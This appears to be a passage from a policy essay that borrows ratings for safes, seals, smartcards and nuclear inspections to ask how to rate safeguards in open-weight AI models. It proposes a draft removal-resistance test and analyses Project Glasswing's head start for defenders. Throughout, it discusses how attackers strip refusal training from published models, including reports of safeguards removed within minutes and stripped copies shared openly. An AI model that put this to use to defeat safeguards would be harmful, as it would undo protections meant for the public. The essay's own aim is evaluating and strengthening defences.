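| Forced | Damage that is obvious in normal use | 10 man-minutes | No requirement |

Secret entry has its own figure because losing a secret does more damage when the owner doesn't know about it. An officer who finds a cabinet broken open can change the codes and cancel the plans inside, but will go on using them if a spy photographs them and leaves no trace. Blaze writes that for confidential material, discovering a successful attack promptly can matter almost as much as preventing it. The distinction is less useful to a jeweller, who can see when diamonds are missing.

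Ratings against secret attack also need to be longer because, as Blaze points out, an intruder can spread many attacks on locks over several visits. Someone who forces a cabinet open has to finish before anyone arrives, so ten minutes of resistance may be enough in a guarded building.

GSA's test rules differ from UL's, so ten minutes on a GSA label and ten minutes of UL working time represent different amounts of protection. GSA's clock starts when the testers pick up their equipment and stops only for safety precautions and rest, so it includes time spent changing tools, which UL leaves out. GSA testers may use any number of methods, but no more than two people may work at once, and their tools may weigh no more than 150 pounds (68 kilograms). They may use commercial power drills for covert entry but only unpowered tools for forced entry. Entry includes making a hole of any size from which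 someone could extract material, because a narrow slot is enough to remove a sheet of paper.

The meaning of a rating term can change over time. The DoD Lock Program's *Introduction to GSA approved Security Containers* lists 30 minutes of surreptitious protection for the old Class 1 and 20 hours for Class 5. Much of that difference may come from a change in definition, since "surreptitious" also included covert entry before October 1990. A buyer who compared the two labels without knowing this would think the older cabinets were far worse at resisting entry that leaves no trace, although nobody had measured that separately. Step counts for model safeguards are misleading in a similar way when their tests define failure differently.

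Blaze warns against treating any of these ratings as a firm limit. Testers work in a laboratory with good tools, so a real intruder will usually take longer. Even a container with no forced-entry rating may take an hour or more to open in the field. But if somebody invents a better tool after the test, the true time could be much shorter than the rating. The GSA allows for this by continuing to test approved cabinets and removing a design from its list when a new technique defeats it.

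### Points for effort

Physical tests time an actual attack. For computer products, evaluators often need to compare attacks that depend more on expertise or inside knowledge. The Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of computer products, uses a points system called attack potential. EURO-MILS's *Addendum to CEM* lists its five factors: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment. The evaluator scores an attack on each factor and adds up the points. A higher total means a more demanding attack.

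GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure chips and devices, gives the range of points for the first four factors. Suppose that several experts work for more than six months to remove a safeguard from a published model, and that their ordinary computers add no points for equipment. Their attack would score 27:

| Factor | Range in the general method | This attack |
|---|---|---|
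| Elapsed time | 1 for under a week, up to 19 for over six months | 19 |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman, up to 8 for multiple experts | 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 for public information, up to 11 for critical secrets | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 for unlimited access, up to 10 for difficult access | 0 |
| Equipment | Rises as equipment becomes more specialised | 0 |
| Total | | 27 |

A built-in safeguard in an open-weight model scores zero for knowledge and opportunity because the weights are available to everyone and an attacker can work on them for as long as necessary. It can score points only for time, expertise and equipment. A product that its maker keeps secret and under guard could score up to 21 points for knowledge and opportunity.

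The total can also hide which resources an attack needs, which is what matters most to a decision-maker. An attack could score 19 because it takes more than six months, or because it needs critical inside information (11 points) and several experts (8 points). A patient amateur might manage the first attack but not the second. A removal cost avoids this problem by listing data, computing and labour separately.

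*Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (Joint Interpretation Library, 2020) divides each attack on a smartcard, such as a bank card, into two phases: identification, in which someone works out the attack for the first time, and exploitation, in which someone carries it out again. The distinction matters because an attack that took experts months to find may be easy to repeat once somebody publishes a script. Evaluators score each phase and add the scores.

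GlobalPlatform scores finding an attack separately from repeating it, and the two scores can differ widely. An attack that takes multiple experts more than four months to find scores 13 for that stage, with 6 points for time and 7 for expertise. If a layman can repeat it in less than a day, repeating it scores 3 for time and 0 for expertise. The total for these two factors is 16, but a person with the script faces only the 3 points for repeating the attack. GlobalPlatform describes the scaling of attacks as catastrophic, and notes that manufacturers regularly patch connected devices but often can't update smartcards easily. A published model is like a smartcard in this respect, so anyone rating its safeguard should publish both scores and not just their sum.

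### Seals and tamper evidence

A lock is meant to delay an intruder, and a seal, such as a numbered plastic strap on a shipping container, to show that somebody has been inside. Some standards combine the two functions, and others allow a device to react to an intrusion on its own.

FIPS 140-3, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets four security levels for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that holds encryption keys. Its physical requirements, which atsec (2019) summarises, specify what protection a hardware module must have:

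- Level 1 requires production-grade components.
- Level 2 adds tamper evidence and an opaque covering or enclosure.
- Level 3 adds a strong enclosure or coating, protection against direct probing, and circuits that detect and respond when someone opens a cover or door.
- Level 4 extends detection and response to an envelope around the module, and adds protection against extreme operating conditions and deliberately induced faults.

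Unlike a safe rating, these levels do not state how many minutes a module can withstand an attack. The main practical change comes at Level 3, where the module itself responds to tampering, usually by erasing its secrets, whereas Level 2 relies on a person to notice the damage. DataLocker, a maker of encrypted drives, says the older version of the standard requires the module to delete all unencrypted keys when someone opens a removable cover. Utimaco's *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments* recommends the highest level for places where nobody can guarantee physical security, although Utimaco has an interest in the recommendation because it sells such modules.

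Seals depend entirely on people, and the evidence on how well they work is discouraging. Roger Johnston led a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States that spent many years trying to defeat seals. The laboratory's *Tamper Indicating Seals* (2006) defines defeating a seal as opening it and then resealing it, with the original or a counterfeit, without detection, so cutting a strap and walking away doesn't count.

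In an early study, *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, Johnston and Garcia learned how to defeat all 94 of the commercial and government seals they examined, most of which were in widespread use. They made 132 successful entries, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (1997). A larger follow-up, *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002), assessed 198 more seals and demonstrated 289 different attacks, at least one for each seal. Every seal could be defeated quickly with low-tech methods available to almost anyone.

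Price was a poor guide to quality, and high-tech seals were no harder to defeat than many simple ones. The researchers often found that a small change to a seal, or to how people used it, would have greatly improved it, but users almost never made these changes. The results show that skilled people can defeat common seals, but they do not measure how often thieves succeed.

A seal doesn't slow an intruder down, so it is useful only if somebody inspects it. If inspectors check one container in ten and recognise half of the tampered seals they see, they will catch 5 per cent of intrusions. A seal that is harder to fake could at most double that figure, while checking every container would multiply it by ten. Inspection also helps only if the inspector can act on the result, such as by rejecting the cargo.

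Inspection also comes after the event. A conventional seal has to store the evidence of tampering until somebody looks at it, and the intruder can meanwhile hide that evidence by repairing or replacing the seal. *New Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2006) proposes "anti-evidence" seals instead, which hold secret information from the start and erase it when they detect an intrusion. An intruder who doesn't know the information can't restore it, but an inspector still has to check whether it is there.

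### Tamper evidence for a downloaded model

The simplest seal for a model is a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one weight produces a different code. If a developer publishes the hash of the original, anyone can check whether a copy matches it. A hospital, for example, can check that nobody altered its model on the way from the developer's server.

A hash check does little against someone who removes a safeguard on purpose, because that person is the only one who can inspect the copy and has no reason to report the result. It also can't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, since a hospital's own fine-tuning would change the hash just as an attacker's would.

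Inspection is more practical where people share models. A hosting site could run a standard set of dangerous requests on every modified model uploaded to it and compare the answers with those of the original. When 10a Labs searched Hugging Face, it found that stripped models are often posted openly. Testing could help the site remove them sooner, but it would miss private copies, and people could move to sites that don't test. A developer could also use the results to learn when the first stripped copy appeared in public, which is the latest date the protected period could have ended.

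Automatic erasure of the kind that FIPS 140-3 requires at Level 3 would not work for an ordinary weight file, which can't detect that someone is changing it. Erasing one copy would also achieve nothing if the attacker had kept another. With more control over the hardware, a developer could encrypt the weights and supply them only inside modules that delete the key when someone opens the case. That might suit a small group of vetted customers, but users could not freely download and modify the model, so it would no longer have open weights.

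### A draft rating for a model safeguard

A useful rating for a built-in safeguard could have the same form as the label on a GSA cabinet. For the class of attacker with a modest budget, it might read:

> The safeguard withstands 400 person-hours of attack by two experienced machine-learning engineers who have $10,000 for computing and data and can use any published method. It counts as having failed if the engineers recover half of the blocked capability.

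Four hundred hours is about five weeks of full-time work for two people. The figures are illustrative, and nobody has shown that a current safeguard would earn this rating. The full entry behind the label would need more detail:

| Element | Draft requirement | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Two experienced engineers, with no secret information from the developer | GSA limit of two people |
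| Tools | $10,000 for computing and data, all published kinds of tampering, with and without relevant documents supplied | UL and GSA tool lists |
| Working time | 400 person-hours, including the search for data and settings, with machine time listed separately | GSA man-hours |
| Partial failure | The model recovers half of the safety gap | Partial access in EN 1143-1 |
| Complete failure | The model recovers nine-tenths of the safety gap | Complete access in EN 1143-1 |
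| Cost of repetition | Time, money and skill needed once the method is known | Smartcard exploitation score |

The first three rows follow an established way of describing a threat. The *Standard Test Method for Timed Evaluation of Forced-Entry-Resistant Systems* (2021), from the American standards body ASTM, defines the threat to a building by the tools, the number of attackers and the sophistication of the attack. Leaving out any of these would make the working time hard to interpret. For example, 400 hours by students with one laptop would be a much weaker test than 400 hours by specialists with rented chips.

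For the model whose danger score rose from 4 before removal to 76 after, partial failure would come at a score of 40, halfway between the two, and complete failure at about 69. If the limit for release were 50, the model would reach partial failure while still under the limit. Similarly, a safe fails its test once it has a six-square-inch hole, before a burglar can get a hand through. Testers should also apply TamperBench's condition that the model keep at least 90 per cent of its general ability.

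This definition of failure is harder to apply to filtered training data. The developer would need to know how dangerous the model would have been without the filter, and few developers will train a second large model to find out. Defining failure as a fixed score on a test of hazardous knowledge would be cheaper. Different tests could produce very different ratings, so the label would have to name the test.

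The working-time rule deliberately counts preparation, unlike the safe standards. GSA testers may study a cabinet and plan their methods before the clock starts, and the EN 1143-1 team may run exploratory attacks. For a model, finding the right data and settings may be most of the work, while the final training run may take only hours. If testers left out preparation, the rating would measure little more than the speed of their chips. The effort needed to repeat a removal belongs in a separate row because someone who copies a published method avoids nearly all of the preparation.

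Computer security also uses tests with a fixed budget. *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), a European standard, defines skill levels for evaluators and estimates the work for each task, so that an evaluation can fit a planned length of time. With a similar arrangement, a developer would know the price of a safeguard test in advance. Passing the test would show only that one team failed to remove the safeguard within its budget. A more skilled team might succeed in half the time, just as EN 1143-1 results depend on the testers' skill.

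Existing research could fill in parts of the entry. Deep Ignorance supplies the computing time, the amount of text and the results with documents provided, and TamperBench supplies a range of attacks and a check on general ability. A new test would mainly have to record the hours of skilled work. That figure may also be the least stable, because AI systems can now do a good deal of programming and research that used to take people days. The tools row should therefore state which AI assistants the testers used.

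### Where the comparison fails

A burglar who wants to practise on a General Services Administration (GSA) security cabinet must first get one. The GSA's *Filing Cabinet, Legal and Letter Size, Uninsulated, Security* (2000) restricts sales to the federal government, authorised contractors and other officially approved organisations. The agency keeps manufacturers' drawings confidential and shares information about special entry techniques only with people who need it. According to the National Archives' *GSA Containers & Security*, containers that leave the control of the government or cleared contractors may not be reused for classified material, since someone could have tampered with them. These restrictions make practice harder and riskier, though they are far from perfect.

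Anyone can download an open-weight model and practise on it in private. Every copy is identical, so a method that works on one works on all of them. Blaze describes how uniformity also weakens safes. Many safes contain relockers, which jam the bolts when they detect an attack. On mass-produced safes, an expert can predict where the relockers are and avoid them. Some expensive safes have relockers in random positions, so an intruder has to work more cautiously on each one. The defence in *Fool's Gold*, which corrupts a model's answers after someone strips out its refusals, is a little like a relocker, but it is in the same place in every downloaded copy.

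Failure is also much less risky for someone attacking a model at home than for a burglar. Suppose that each attempt on a safe has a 1 per cent chance of success, and that the police catch the burglar after one failure in five. The burglar's chance of getting in before being arrested is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2), or about 5 per cent. Someone attacking a model at home can reload the original weights and try again. With the same odds per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, and repeating a hopeless method will not make it work, but the comparison shows how much of a safe's protection comes from the risk of arrest.

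Attackers can also divide the work of removing a model's safeguards. The GSA and EN 1143-1 rules allow only two people to work on a safe at once, so person-hours correspond fairly closely to elapsed time. But any number of people or machines can work on separate copies of a model. If the work divided perfectly, a safeguard rated at 400 person-hours could delay two engineers by five weeks but twenty engineers by only two and a half working days.

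The last difference is that the developer cannot detect an attacker working on downloaded weights, and nobody will interrupt the work, whether it takes ten minutes or 400 hours. By contrast, EN 1143-1 gives noisy tools a higher coefficient because somebody might hear them, and a ten-minute forced-entry rating makes sense if help can arrive in less than ten minutes. Delaying the removal of an AI safeguard can still be useful, but only if other people use the time to reduce the harm that the unsafeguarded model could do.

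## When delay reduces harm

Engineers who protect nuclear plants follow a rule from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, that a barrier's delay counts only after someone has noticed the intruder. Applied literally, this rule would give no credit to a safeguard built into a published model, because nobody notices when an attacker starts work on a downloaded copy. To earn credit, the safeguard's delay has to reduce harm even when nobody detects the attack.

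### Detection, delay and response

A protected site has sensors to detect an intruder, barriers to slow the intruder down and guards to respond. Delay before detection is "of no value", according to Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor (2007), in *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual*, because it gives the guards no extra time. Aragon (2013), in *Physical Protection System Design*, expresses the rule as a comparison of two times, which can be written as:

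*R* > *G*

Here *R* is the time the intruder still needs after the first alarm, and *G* is the time the guards need to respond, including checking that the alarm is real, passing it on, collecting equipment and reaching the intruder.

Suppose a thief needs 1 minute to cut through a fence, 1 minute to cross a yard, 4 minutes to force a door and 15 minutes to open a safe. The whole job takes 21 minutes. The table shows what happens if only one of these barriers has a working sensor, which sounds once the thief has got through it.

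| Working sensor | Time the thief still needs (*R*) | Guards need 12 minutes | Guards need 18 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 20 minutes | In time | In time |
| Door | 15 minutes | In time | Too late |
| Safe | 0 minutes | Too late | Too late |

The barriers are the same in every row. If the only sensor is on the safe, replacing the safe with one that takes an hour to break into would not help, because the guards would still not learn of the theft until it was over.

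Sandia's engineers use the term "critical detection point" for the last point at which an alarm still leaves guards enough time to respond. That point is the door for the faster guards and the fence for the slower ones, so even a perfect sensor on the safe would raise the alarm too late for either. Suppose all three sensors are now switched on, and that the fence sensor catches half of all intruders and the door sensor 80 per cent. If the two work independently, the faster guards have a 1 − 0.5 × 0.2, or 90 per cent, chance of an alarm in time. The slower guards have a 50 per cent chance, because only the fence sensor can alert them early enough.

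Training slides from the National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025) still put the rule of "delay after detection" first among the principles for using barriers.

### Published weights have no alarm

*R* is measured from detection, so it is zero for an attack that nobody detects. If the attacker later posts the stripped model, the developer finds out too late, as guards do when their only sensor is on the safe. The developer also has no way to interrupt the attack. Under Sandia's rule, a safeguard that holds for a year therefore earns no more credit than one that holds for an afternoon.

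That conclusion is too harsh, because Sandia wrote the rule for attacks that guards can interrupt. People can prepare for the misuse of an AI model without knowing who will misuse it. They know when the developer published it, and they can assume that somebody began working on the safeguard the same day. In this respect publication can do the job of an alarm. A version of the rule for published models might be:

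*W* + *L* > *D*

*W* is the warning defenders get before the release, *L* is the protected period, and *D* is the time defenders need to prepare. If they need twelve months and the safeguard holds for six, they need more than six months' warning.

Defenders who have not finished preparing when a safeguard fails can still prevent some of the harm, whereas guards who reach a safe after it has been emptied achieve nothing. Suppose that full preparation would prevent 60 per cent of the harm and that protection grows in proportion to preparation. Defenders who are halfway through when the safeguard fails would prevent about 30 per cent.

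An undetected delay can reduce harm in three ways. It can give people time to prepare, the capability may become less dangerous in the meantime, and some attackers may give up.

### Time to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner observes that training the best model keeps getting more expensive, while matching any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government that wanted to keep one dangerous capability out of everyone's hands would therefore have to watch more people and smaller machines every year. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under scrutiny because of the traces in the soil.

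Toner concludes that a permanent ban on access would be both invasive and ineffective, but also thinks that opponents of such bans should do more than reject them, because the dangerous capability will still arrive. The alternative is to use what Toner calls an adaptation buffer, the limited period between when we know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and when they can do it. Developers can lengthen this buffer by delaying the date when the capability becomes widely available, which increases *L* in the inequality above. Researchers can lengthen it by forecasting the capability earlier, which increases *W*.

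Toner's main example of useful delay is the lag between private frontier models and open models of similar ability. A durable safeguard could lengthen that lag, but only until somebody publishes an equally capable model without such a safeguard.

For cybersecurity, Toner suggests teaching operators of critical infrastructure about the attacks they will face, building the best new models into defensive software, and planning for recovery from major attacks. For biology, the suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and investing in vaccines that work against many pathogens. Toner offers these as sketches and does not claim expertise in either field.

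*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) makes a similar case in more general terms. It describes adaptation as a crucial complement to measures that change what AI systems can do, and defines resilience as society's capacity to adapt. Its framework covers measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage, and these can take very different amounts of time. A hospital worried about hacking might set up better backups within weeks but need years to replace its old equipment. *D* is therefore a range of values, and even a short protected period may be long enough for some of these measures.

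Both arguments depend on somebody using the extra time. A guard force has a duty to respond, and its managers can measure how quickly it does so, but a water company may have no such duty when a developer publishes a model, and may not hear about it. If nobody prepares, the same harm starts later. A safeguard that delays harm by six months receives a quarter of full credit over a two-year planning horizon, but only 5 per cent if the harm continues at the same rate for ten years.

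Toner accepts that making good use of a buffer would take several large, urgent projects, and that very fast AI progress could create several new threats at once. A new technique could also make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would end a buffer without warning.

Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) says that defenders learn by working with capable models, but that every expansion of access also lets in more people who might misuse them. The company, which publishes open-weight models itself, therefore judges a release partly by how ready the outside world is. It also notes that access must widen quickly enough that what defenders learn is still relevant.

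A developer that claims credit for preparation time should therefore be able to say who will prepare, what they will do and roughly how long they will need. Without that information, a regulator can estimate *L* but has nothing to compare it with.

### Two nuclear policies built on time

Nuclear inspectors have used such comparisons for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not secretly turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its inspection goal covers both how much material could be missing (the quantity component) and how soon inspectors would find out (the timeliness component).

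The second component depends on conversion time, the time a country would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's guidance that detection time should roughly match conversion time. The guidance assumes a well-prepared country, which already has all the necessary facilities, has tested its processes and has built the non-nuclear parts. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) gives these figures:

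| Material | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as pure, unirradiated compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

Most of these goals would fail Sandia's test. A country that diverted plutonium metal just after an inspection could finish the parts about three weeks before the one-month deadline. Even where the deadline matches the time needed to make the parts, other governments would have no time left to respond. The goals make more sense as a deterrent, since a government that expects inspectors to detect a diversion soon may decide not to attempt one. They also reflect what inspectors can manage, and many countries would need longer than the worst-case assumptions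 allow. According to the Washington think tank FDD (2017), the agency emphasises the quantity component when it evaluates its own results.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran relied on delay more directly. Its negotiators focused on breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. This was a cautious measure because it left out the further work of building a usable weapon. US officials put breakout time at two to three months before the deal, and the deal aimed to keep it at a year or more for at least ten years. Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,100. It also agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to at most 3.67 per cent, far below weapons grade.

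The longer breakout time was useful because inspectors were watching, and without them a year's delay might have achieved very little. If inspectors needed one month to notice a breakout attempt, other governments would have had eleven months to negotiate, impose sanctions or attack the sites. Before the deal, they would have had one or two months.

The delay also depended on the deal surviving. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran later expanded its enrichment. In February 2023, a senior US defence official estimated the breakout time at about 12 days.

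A regulator could borrow the idea of timing checks by how fast a protection might fail. If testers expect a model's safeguard to last six months, someone could check every month for copies with the safeguard removed and whether defenders are on schedule. But these checks would be much less thorough than nuclear inspections. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear controls were at least partly enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Published weights have no such bottleneck, because an inspector can count centrifuges in a known building but can't visit every computer that holds a copy.

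### When the danger fades

Video games provide some unusually direct evidence of what temporary protection is worth. Many PC game publishers use Denuvo, a program that makes games harder to copy, although hackers often break it eventually. William Volckmann, a research associate at the University of North Carolina, measured how much revenue publishers lose when that happens in *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games* (2024). According to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, the study covered 86 protected games released on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022.

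Hackers break some games within days and others after months. Volckmann, whom TweakTown quotes on this point, used the randomness of that timing to estimate how much revenue the protection saved. The comparison would be misleading if hackers broke the most popular games first, but heise's *Games* reports that neither price nor user ratings explained how quickly they broke a game. Volckmann did not have sales figures, so the study used Steam reviews and player counts instead.

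When a game's copy protection was broken in the first week, the publisher lost about 20 per cent of revenue, and when it was broken after six weeks, about 5 per cent, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*. After twelve weeks a break made almost no difference, because most games had already earned nearly all their revenue. Press reports differ somewhat on the average loss. Heise gives 15 per cent over the first twelve weeks, with a median of 20 per cent, and Slashdot gives 19 per cent.

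These figures rely on reviews and player counts, which are imperfect guides to sales, particularly if piracy also changes how many people write reviews. All 86 games had Denuvo, so the sample leaves out games whose publishers didn't think protection was worth paying for. How quickly hackers broke the protection might also depend on something the study did not measure, such as how much they wanted to play the game.

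Still, the study shows that a protection can be worth buying even if everyone expects it to fail. Twelve weeks of protection prevented nearly all the revenue loss from piracy, although pirated copies stayed available afterwards.

Whether this applies to a dangerous AI capability depends on how quickly the danger fades. Suppose the yearly harm from an unsafeguarded model halves every *h* months. A safeguard that prevents all harm for *L* months and then fails would avoid this share of the total:

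1 − 2^(−*L*/*h*)

If the rate of harm halves every three months, six months of protection avoid 75 per cent of the total harm. If it halves every two years, they avoid 16 per cent. If the rate never declines, the share avoided approaches zero as the harm is counted over a longer period.

Games lose value as players move on to newer ones, and some AI capabilities may similarly become less dangerous over time. A model that can find flaws in today's software becomes less useful to a hacker as people fix those flaws or replace the software. Toner thinks stronger models can, in some cases, help somewhat in defending against weaker ones. A model that can help someone make a known virus is different, because the virus will be just as dangerous in five years unless people develop and distribute a vaccine or treatment. Much of the drop in danger therefore comes from people's preparations, so a developer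 shouldn't count the same benefit twice, once for the delay and once for the preparations.

Thinking Machines Lab similarly points out that a model held back today can become less risky to release later. This is true if defences have improved, but it is much less reassuring if the model only looks safer because other public models have caught up and raised the baseline.

### Attackers who give up

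Deterrence is useful even without an alarm or a plan for using the extra time. Whitehead and colleagues accept that delay can deter intruders, but they leave deterrence out of their analysis because it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to measure. They also warn against assuming that a plant has deterred attackers just because nobody has attacked it.

Similarly, if a year passes with no known misuse of a published model, the safeguard may have deterred people. But perhaps nobody wanted to misuse the model, or someone misused it without being noticed.

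Counting the people who give up would probably overstate the benefit. If the safeguard stops 70 of 100 people who want harmful help from a new model, but 50 of those 70 get the same help from another model, it has prevented only 20 attempts. The people who give up may also be the least dangerous. If those 20 would have caused 5 per cent of the expected harm, a release policy should credit deterrence with reducing expected harm by 5 per cent.

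Any deterrence also weakens as copies without the safeguard spread. Because deterrence is so hard to measure, a decision-maker has good reason to treat it as a small extra benefit unless a developer has evidence about the particular users and harms involved.

### What defenders did with Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Anthropic withheld the model from the public so that these partners could find and fix flaws in important software first. In June it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, including some in power, water and health care, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The project shows how defenders use a head start, but it is not evidence of how long a built-in safeguard lasts, because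 Anthropic created the delay by keeping the model on its own servers.

Nobody knew how long the head start would be. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and thought they might release them without safeguards against misuse. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend at developing exploits, the programs that turn a flaw into a working attack. The UK AI Security Institute found recent open-weight models four to five months behind the leading closed ones on narrow hacking tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. Adding these two gaps gives a crude estimate that an open-weight model might match Mythos Preview in the spring of 2027, though the institute cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat Mythos Preview's jump. *Open-Weight Model Advances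 Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that open models had already made the debate over restricting access pointless.

Defenders found flaws very quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company and its partners had already found more than 10,000 serious ones. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older model two versions earlier. By October, Anthropic put the number of flaws that Glasswing had found and verified between April and July at 129,000 or more, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

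Fixing the flaws took much longer, at least in open-source software, where outsiders can follow some of the progress. Volunteers maintain much of this software. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported the flaws to the projects' maintainers. The figures below include two comparison cases from outside the partnership.

| Who had to fix the flaws | Flaws reported or found | Flaws fixed |
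|---|---|---|
| Open-source maintainers, serious flaws only, by 22 May | 530 | 75 (14 per cent) |
| Open-source maintainers, all flaws, by 2 November | 5,087 | 629 (12 per cent) |
| Mozilla, for Firefox 150 | 271 | 271 |
| Companies checking their own code with Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, over three weeks | Not published | More than 2,100 |
| Maintainers of 15 open-source projects checked by KIberschutz | 120 | About 96 (80 per cent) |

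The November figures come from KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis that compared Anthropic's public records with a critical account by a security company. KIberblick also runs KIberschutz, the small flaw-finding service in the last row.

The critical account, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), gives a much lower rate of repair. It compares 217 fixes with 37,966 findings, less than 1 per cent, and counts only 15 new fixes between early September and early November. KIberblick confirms the numbers but disagrees with VulnCheck's reading of them. The 217 are only the flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while 629 had received a patch. Outside firms had reviewed only about 17 per cent of the findings, and maintainers can't fix flaws that haven't been reported to them. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck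 sells data on software flaws. But even the more favourable repair rate, about one in eight after seven months, is still low.

Mythos Preview sped up finding flaws more than it sped up any later step. Someone still has to confirm that a flaw is real, report it, write a patch and persuade users to install it. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Poor reports add to the work. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner did not describe vulnerabilities. KIberschutz checks every finding before reporting it, which may explain its much higher repair rate, although it works on a tiny scale.

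Companies patched faster than volunteers, which supports the objection that time is wasted unless somebody is responsible for using it. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code. The comparison is rough, since the companies used a different model and Anthropic did not publish how many flaws the companies found. Glasswing's partners may also have fixed large numbers of flaws in their own products, but outsiders can't see most of those repairs. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objected in particular to how much of the data Anthropic withheld.

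Pressure on defenders was still growing in the autumn. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical flaw disclosures that became known as "Black October" and cites a report that emergency responders were under strain. Lambert takes the strain as a sign that the system is working, because more people are now trying to fix the internet's software. The strain also suggests that extra months would not have been enough without more people to do the repairs.

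Glasswing's effect on harm is harder to establish. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and argues that the danger was overstated. But the number would also be low if defenders had fixed the flaws before attackers found them.

Glasswing's partners could also use the model's full abilities while attackers could not, an advantage that a protected period would not automatically provide. When a developer publishes a safeguarded model, defenders and attackers download the same copy, and a safeguard that blocks hacking can also block the search for flaws. The Hacker News describes a test of 50 hacking tasks on Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic hosts. The safeguards blocked all 50 tasks for ordinary users and 46 for users approved for defensive work. Users approved for simulated attacks met no blocks and completed 34 tasks. For the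 protected period to help defenders in the same way, a developer would therefore have to give vetted defenders a less restricted version, preferably before publishing the weights.

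## Why the protected period can be shorter than the test suggests

A durability test usually measures how long one team needs to remove a safeguard with the equipment and methods available at the time. After release, many teams can work on the same weights, computing gets cheaper, AI systems take over more of the skilled work, and other developers publish their own models. A safeguard that would delay one team for a year may therefore give defenders much less than a year to prepare.

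### One success is enough

Suppose 50 people independently try to remove a safeguard, and each has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

If 50 attackers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of removing a safeguard, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92 per cent. Whoever succeeds can then share the unprotected copy with everyone else. A tester who hired one such attacker would correctly report that the safeguard defeats 95 per cent of attempts. To bring the overall chance down to 10 per cent, the developer would have to cut each attacker's chance to about one in 475.

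The calculation somewhat understates the safeguard's protection. Attackers read the same papers and use the same tools, so their failures are not independent. If all 50 were bound to succeed or fail together, the chance that any succeeded would be only 5 per cent. Some successful attackers will also keep the copy to themselves. Even with independent attempts, if only one successful attacker in five shares the copy, the chance that one becomes public falls to about 40 per cent.

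But 50 may be far too few. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* counted at least 1,055 accounts that had published stripped models on Hugging Face by March 2026, up from about 640 before software automated the work. If 1,000 people each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of removing a safeguard and sharing the result, there would still be a 63 per cent chance of a public copy.

The number of attackers also affects how long a safeguard lasts. Suppose a team needs 12 months on average to remove it. If success is mostly luck, so that a team is as likely to succeed in one week as in any other, the fastest of 50 teams will need about a week on average. But if removal takes a lot of work that nobody can skip, and teams finish at evenly spread times between 6 and 18 months, the fastest will still need a little over 6 months. A single test that ends after 12 months can't distinguish these cases.

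Ordinary refusal training has recently protected models for only very short periods. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a reprint of a Financial Times investigation, quotes the creator of a popular removal program, who reported stripping the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. The newspaper's staff used the program to do the same to Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than 10 minutes, without specialist hardware.

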